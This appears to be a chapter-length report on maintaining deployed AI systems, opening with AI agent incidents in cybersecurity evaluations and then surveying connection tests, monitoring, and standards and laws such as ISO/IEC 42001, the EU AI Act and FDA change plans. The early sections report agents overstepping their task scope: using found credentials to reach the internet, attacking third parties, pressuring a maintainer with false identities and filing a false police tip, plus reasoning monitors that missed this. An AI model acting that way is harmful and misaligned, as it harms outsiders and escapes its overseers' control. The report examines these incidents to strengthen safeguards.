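In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own conduct). It withdrew that judgement on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The first review had missed this incident because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set in which the model also had internet access.

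The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model accidentally made its own task impossible, tried and failed eight times to exit, and then attacked a third party's machine. The model's ability to abandon a task is therefore another setting to test before a run.

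Anthropic now attributes the models' behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. The evidence is most detailed for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

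Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with changes. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that they might be, but did not significantly change what it did. Telling it unambiguously that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The runs in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a single line about scope at the start of the prompt seems like weak protection.

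The network setting remains just as important despite these findings. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates, partly because the newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

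Anthropic was assessing its own models and relied heavily on other language models to classify their outputs. An independent review would help, and METR has agreed to do one. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but that report covers the company's use of AI in research and is separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR does not appear to have published the investigation's findings by that date.

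### The UK AI Security Institute's deliberate settings

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had intentionally allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to show what a capable attacker could do with the models.

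Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

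The network and the classifiers would have passed an audit because both were set as AISI intended, but the reasoning behind the settings was outdated. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, less capable models, and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. It also had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not detect unusual outgoing traffic until 28 July. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour.

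In some runs, one unintended configuration error in the prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. This explains only part of the behaviour, because an agent also acted this way in some runs with the correct instructions.

AISI is building finer network controls for these tests and will require a specific justification each time it grants internet access. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

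### Five checks and their limits

| Check | What it would have caught | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| A connection test that must fail before a run starts | Open internet access in Irregular's environments | AISI's deliberate access, and probably OpenAI's July incident, in which models exploited an unknown flaw |
| Expiry dates on disabled safeguards | AISI's outdated risk decision | Internet access that nobody knew about |
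| One named owner across organisations | Probably the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular | A fault that the owner has no means of seeing |
| Automatic comparison of declared and observed settings | Open internet access, and private reasoning leaking into training | A setting that matches a bad decision, or one that nobody listed |
| Review of past runs | All four Anthropic incidents, but only afterwards | Anything outside the runs or behaviours that the review covers |

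For the connection test, software inside the environment tries to reach an outside server controlled by the evaluator. It tries the server's name, its numeric address and any proxy. If an attempt succeeds, the run doesn't start. The test has to cover every machine the model might reach and use any credentials the exercise contains. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during its task, so a test from its starting machine alone might not have revealed the problem.

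A connection test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the safety settings, such as a fault in the outside server. The evaluator should first confirm that an ordinary connected computer can reach that server. Repeating the test during a long run can detect a connection that opens later.

An expiry date makes someone decide again whether a safeguard should stay off. If nobody renews the exception, the software turns the safeguard back on. For AISI, an exception that expired with each new model would have worked better than a fixed date, since the risk rose with the models' abilities. Expiry dates help only if the owner reconsiders the risk at each renewal. In the Irregular tests, Anthropic would presumably have renewed the exception, because it wanted the classifiers off. A stricter rule would have helped there, with the software keeping each safeguard on until the environment had passed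 that day's connection test. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers it uses for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents from its July disclosure.

The named owner signs the list of settings for both companies, has access to both sets of test results and can stop a run. Without such a person, each company can assume that the other has checked. The Record quotes Woodward, who criticised Irregular's post for giving no dates, no named owners for its corrective measures and no criteria for outsiders to verify them.

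The automatic comparison repeats the audit at the start of every run and at intervals during the run. The observed values should come from sources that the model can't write to. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A network log would have recorded the outside connections regardless of what the model wrote. One expert quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* recommends blocking outgoing connections by default and logging every attempt.

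A review of past runs should start from a complete list, such as the billing records for the model's API, so that reviewers don't miss a set of transcripts, as happened in Anthropic's first review. NIST found that AI reviewers worked best with concrete examples of what to look for and what to ignore, and it expects evaluators to keep inspecting transcripts manually as well. METR's initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

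Reviews also need to happen soon after the runs. In October, Anthropic disclosed less serious cases from a wider review. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic didn't find the tip until 28 September, and that the police called the delay unacceptable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

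The review's detection rate is hard to measure with so few known cases. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. But a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic knew about these four when it designed the scan. Adding several dozen invented transcripts, written by people who had no part in designing the scan, would give a better estimate of the detection rate.

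## Standards and laws that apply to maintenance

No standard or law covers all the upkeep of a deployed AI system, but several cover parts of it, usually by requiring a plan, a record of each change, a retest or a notice to someone outside the organisation. Laws bind everyone in their scope. Most standards are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them, and independent auditors can certify organisations against some of them.

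### Software maintenance and configuration standards

ISO/IEC/IEEE 14764, *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2022), is the general standard for software maintenance. ISO's catalogue lists this third edition as current. A maintainer who follows it writes a maintenance plan and handles every change through a modification request or problem report. Staff check that the change is feasible, reproduce or verify the problem, approve and record the change, and review the modified system.

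The standard covers test software, test databases and test environments, so it applies to an evaluation harness as much as to the product. It excludes operation, such as backups and system administration. This exclusion could cause problems for AI systems, because an operator who changes a classifier's threshold on a control panel may consider the change part of operation. Filing a modification request is safer, because the change affects what users receive.

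The standard also distinguishes adaptive maintenance, which keeps software usable when its environment changes, from additive maintenance, which gives it new functions. Updating the insurance firm's tool for a new claims deadline is adaptive, and letting the tool issue refunds is additive. After an adaptive change, the tool should still pass most of the old regression tasks. An additive change needs new tasks because the old ones don't test the new function.

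The main international guide to configuration records is ISO 10007, *Quality management — Guidelines for configuration management* (2017). It covers planning and the four functions of configuration management. It isn't meant for certification, but an organisation can use it to meet the traceability requirements of ISO 9001, the widely certified quality management standard. ISO confirmed the 2017 edition in 2023 and has since marked it for revision. The comment period on a working draft of the fourth edition has closed.

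IEEE 828 sets minimum requirements for configuration management, including software builds and releases (IEEE, 2012). IEEE made it inactive on 30 March 2023 under a rule for standards that go ten years without revision, and has authorised a project with a similar title. The 2012 text still works as a checklist, but a contract that requires compliance with "the current IEEE 828" refers to an inactive standard.

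NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (SP 800-128) gives US federal agencies more detailed advice. Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues wrote it in 2011, and NIST updated it in 2019. The guide supports the NIST catalogue of security controls that agencies must apply, but it is not itself law. Private firms may adopt it voluntarily or have to follow it under a government contract.

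Its most useful addition is the security impact analysis, in which qualified staff work out how a change could affect existing protections before it is approved. Afterwards they check that the change went in as approved and had no unexpected effects. Emergency changes get a faster review, and changes made outside the process are analyzed and tested later.

An agency may also approve routine changes in advance, and NIST gives new antivirus signatures as an example. Staff must still test and document these changes before putting them in place, according to a footnote. Advance approval seems reasonable for adding a phrase to a blocklist, which is similar to a new signature that usually adds one pattern to a list. It seems unwise for a new version of a safety classifier, even though the classifier resembles antivirus software, because retraining can change the score of every request.

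### AI management and life-cycle standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI. Organisations can be certified against it. To conform, they have to repeat their risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when someone proposes a significant change, and keep evidence of monitoring, internal audits and management reviews. A certificate shows that an auditor found a working process, but not that a particular model is accurate or that the running configuration matches the manifest.

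A companion standard, ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), describes the technical work in more detail. It builds on two older standards for software and systems, keeping some of their processes unchanged, modifying others, and adding new ones for AI, including continuous validation. The standard is voluntary and doesn't prescribe a particular life cycle.

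ISO/IEC 5338 lists "measurable potential decay" among the distinguishing features of AI systems. This covers data drift, in which live inputs change, and concept drift, in which the desired output changes. The standard calls such decay "uniquely measurable" in AI models because a maintainer can validate inputs and outputs. That seems optimistic for a language model, since correct answers to live questions are often late or unavailable. The category also omits changes to the serving configuration and the harness, so a team that monitored only these two kinds of drift would have missed most of the faults at Anthropic.

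### Functional safety and medical software

IEC 61508 applies where people rely on electronics or software to prevent injury. Its second edition dates from 2010, and IEC has been revising it. Before changing a safety function, a maintainer needs an authorised request and an impact analysis. The maintainer then returns to the earliest affected stage of development and repeats the checks from there. The standard is voluntary, but contracts and regulators often call for it, and certification bodies assess products against it.

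The standard sets a numerical failure target for each safety integrity level. At level 2, for example, a protective function that is rarely needed should fail on average between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands. Engineers calculate this rate from random hardware failures. For systematic failures, which include all software faults, the standard prescribes stricter development methods at higher levels instead of a calculated failure rate. It also advises against using AI to correct faults at any level above the lowest.

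For safety-critical AI, ISO/IEC 5338 refers readers to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024. The report divides AI technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it fully, can cover it with extra measures, or can't cover it by any known means. It contains no requirements, but ISO/IEC has been developing a specification, TS 22440, that would contain them.

IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, is the life-cycle standard for medical software. A new edition has been in preparation, so a manufacturer should check which edition its regulator recognises. The standard requires the manufacturer to write a maintenance plan, evaluate problem reports and record every change. For software that wasn't developed under the standard, the manufacturer must record the title, the maker and a unique version. This would be difficult for a manufacturer whose device calls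 a rented model through an alias. Calling a snapshot is better, although a snapshot doesn't identify the classifiers or the inference software.

| Standard | What the maintainer produces | Force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 14764 | Maintenance plan, modification requests | Voluntary guidance |
| ISO 10007 | Configuration records and audits | Voluntary guidance |
| IEEE 828 | Configuration management plan | Voluntary, now inactive |
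| NIST SP 800-128 | Baselines, security impact analyses | Guidance that supports binding controls for US agencies |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk assessments, internal audits, management reviews | Voluntary, certifiable |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Life-cycle records, continuous validation | Voluntary |
| IEC 61508 | Impact analysis, repeated safety checks | Voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it; certifiable |
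| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Nothing specific | Information only |
| IEC 62304 | Maintenance plan, change records, versions of outside software | Voluntary, but many regulators expect it |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of some regulated products. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Before release, it has to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

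A later change may require a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Under Article 3 of the Act, a change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider set out in advance and documented do not count. A provider therefore has a reason to list likely updates, with their tests, in the first assessment.

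The insurance firm's support tool is probably not high-risk. The Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but answering questions about claims is a different use. If an engineer added a tool to the manifest for setting health insurance premiums, the system's purpose would change and the firm could become the provider of a high-risk system, which would require a conformity assessment. Whoever reviews changes to the tool list needs to know that a new tool can have this effect.

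The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life under a written post-market monitoring plan. Companies that use the system must monitor it according to its instructions and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and some other cases. A serious incident involves actual harm, such as injury, or a breach of fundamental rights law, so a provider usually doesn't have to report drift that it finds before anyone is hurt.

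The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which originally faced a deadline of August 2026, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company relying on this exception will need dated change records from before and after the deadline.

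Developers of general-purpose models, such as the one the insurance firm rents, have had separate duties since August 2025. They can use a voluntary code of practice to show compliance. For models that pose systemic risk, the code's signatories write a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, and update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. Further training, new tools, more computing power at inference, a serious incident or doubts about the original evaluations could each do so. If the developer is planning the change itself, it must update the report before releasing the changed model. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

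### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In the US, a medical device manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain future changes at the same time as the device itself. Congress created the legal basis for these plans in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices two years later.

The first is a description of modifications, in which the manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make. An entry such as "improve the model" would be too vague to verify. The manufacturer also states whether the changes will apply to every copy of the device or differ between sites.

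The modification protocol then explains how the manufacturer will make each change, covering the training and test data, the retraining method, the performance tests and their pass marks, and the procedure for releasing the update and informing users. Because the manufacturer sets the pass marks before testing, it can't lower them later to approve a version that falls short.

Finally, the impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together. Changes that are harmless alone may cause harm together, as OpenAI believes its training changes did in the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

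Suppose a hospital monitor uses AI to sound an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. Its approved plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model on data from more hospitals and release the new version if it raises fewer false alarms and detects at least 95% of unstable patients in every age group. A retrained version cuts the false-positive rate from 8% to 6% and detects 96% of unstable patients overall, with no age group below 95%. The manufacturer can document these results and release the new version without seeking approval again.

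Engineers then find that the new version can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, and the company wants to advertise this. The plan doesn't cover prediction, so the company needs a new submission, however accurate the predictions are. If another retrained version detected only 93% of unstable patients over 80, it would fail the protocol and the company couldn't release it under the plan.

Including a plan is voluntary, but a manufacturer that uses one has to follow it. A plan suits changes the manufacturer controls. If the device depended on a rented model and the provider updated it without notice, the plan would offer no protection, because nobody would have run the protocol before the update.

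### State laws on frontier AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

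All covered developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law sets no measure for "substantially", but a large developer's framework must explain how the company decides that a model has changed enough to qualify. Outsiders can then at least compare the company's conduct with its published rule.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but it does not require an independent audit. The law also prohibits materially false statements about whether the developer follows the framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

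New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Its final version closely follows California's approach and does not appear to require an independent audit either, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. WXXI News (October 2026) reported that developers must register from November. Illinois's frontier-AI law needs to be checked separately for update and audit requirements, since even the similar New York and California laws set different deadlines.

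### NIST's review of monitoring methods

A maintainer can comply with a monitoring duty only if there is a sound way to monitor. Rao and colleagues investigated this for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The document reports gaps in monitoring identified by experts and in earlier papers, and it contains no requirements.

The team started with 23 papers and used them to draft a set of monitoring categories, partly with the help of three language models. It then held three workshops in April and May 2025 and expanded the review to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and excerpts from the papers into six categories.

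| Category | What it measures | A problem the review identified |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few reliable correct answers to compare with |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Indirect costs, such as human labour, are hard to track |
| Human factors | Quality and transparency for users | Usage data reveals little about what users intend |
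| Security | Resistance to attack and misuse | A model may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws and policies | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | No settled measure of benefit |

Rao and colleagues concluded that best practices, validated methods and even common terms were still "nascent". Participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against, and some didn't know what to do after finding an anomaly. One paper in the review found that ISO standards and the EU AI Act define "AI system" differently. A company can therefore hold a certificate for a system that the law defines in another way.

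The evidence is expert opinion, so it shows that these problems exist but not how common they are. The team took notes instead of recording the workshops. The report gives a total attendance of more than 250, but the three workshops had 33, 26 and 157 attendees, or 216. More importantly, the review stopped collecting papers in June 2025, and log-probability tracking and several of the other methods for detecting silent updates are newer than that. But none of them establishes whether a change is harmful, so the conclusion that the methods are immature still seems right.

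### A changed safety classifier on an unchanged model

Suppose the developer of the insurance firm's rented model replaces version 14 of its input classifier with version 15 and lowers the threshold from 0.82 to 0.80. The model's weights stay the same.

| Instrument | Record? | Retest? | Notice outside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 14764 and ISO 10007 | Recommended | Recommended by 14764 | No general duty |
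| NIST SP 800-128, at a US agency | Yes | Yes, even with advance approval | No general duty |
| ISO/IEC 42001, at a certified company | Yes | New risk assessment if the change is significant | No general duty |
| IEC 61508 or 62304, if the classifier is part of a covered product | Yes | Yes | Depends on the regulator |
| EU AI Act, for a high-risk system | Yes | New conformity assessment if the modification is substantial | Depends on that assessment |
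| EU code of practice, for a model with systemic risk | Yes | Yes, if the case for accepting the risks may no longer hold | Updated report to the EU's AI Office in that case |
| FDA rules, for a medical device | Yes | Yes | New submission if the change is significant and outside the plan |
| California and New York laws | Not specifically | Not specifically | Only if the framework changes materially or the model counts as substantially modified |

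Almost all the applicable standards and laws call for a record, and most call for some kind of retest. Far fewer call for notice, and none clearly requires the developer to tell the insurance firm when version 15 went live. The AI Act does require developers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation for customers up to date, but those duties concern the model, and a separate classifier may not count as part of it. The state laws have a similar gap, since a developer can argue that it has not modified the model.

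Several of these duties also depend on the result of a test. If version 15 detects 78% of harmful requests where version 14 detected 90%, the developer's case for accepting the model's risks may no longer hold, and under the EU code it would have to update its report. But the developer knows about the drop only if it ran both versions on the same harmful cases. A company that skips the test may sincerely believe that nothing material has changed. In practice, a duty to act on material changes therefore requires testing even changes that look minor.

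The law doesn't require the developer to tell the insurance firm when a classifier version or fallback model changes, but the firm can ask for a contract clause that requires dated notice of each change. Such a clause would be a small burden on the developer. Without it, the firm has to rely on its own planted test cases and a count of refused requests to detect changes.

### Binding numerical limits on drift

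When a rule uses words such as "substantial" or "material", the company that made the change is the first to judge whether it qualifies, often after it has seen the results and promised customers a release date. A numerical limit would remove much of that discretion. Participants in the NIST workshops asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. The FDA's plans show that companies can commit to pass marks in advance, at least for a device with one narrow purpose.

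Writing one limit for every system is much harder. Suppose a law prohibited any update that lowered a test score by more than 3 points. On a 500-task test with a 70% pass rate, an unchanged system would appear to break that limit by chance about 15% of the time. With 3,700 tasks, the risk falls to about 0.2%. The law would have to specify the sample size too, or companies could dismiss real failures as noise.

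The limit also needs a fixed baseline. If each update only has to score within 3 points of the last one, ten updates that each lose 2.9 points would all be legal and would together lower the score from 70% to 41%.

Even a well-measured limit may not correspond to harm. A 3-point loss could be trivial for a tool that suggests email subject lines but very serious for a classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons. Participants told Rao and colleagues that useful measures vary by use, and cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people are under pressure to meet it. According to one paper in the review, standards written today are likely to be inadequate within a year. Limits on changes in the wording of answers look even less promising, since Gao and colleagues found that such changes are a poor guide to differences in accuracy.

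People who want numerical failure targets sometimes use IEC 61508 as a model, but engineers calculate its targets from random hardware failures. Those calculations don't cover a faulty classifier update, which is a systematic failure.

A better rule would require each company to declare its own limits before it makes a change and hold it to them. The declaration would state the test version, the sample size, the fixed baseline, a separate limit for each important type of task, and what happens after a breach. The AI Act already partly does this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to state their accuracy levels in the instructions for use. A universal numerical limit, such as a minimum detection rate for one category of weapons request, would make sense only for a narrow safeguard with an agreed test.

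However, a company could declare limits so loose that it never breaks them. The FDA deals with this by reviewing each plan before approving the device, which takes time and expert staff. A regulator without those resources could start by requiring companies to publish their limits, so that customers could at least compare them before choosing a provider.
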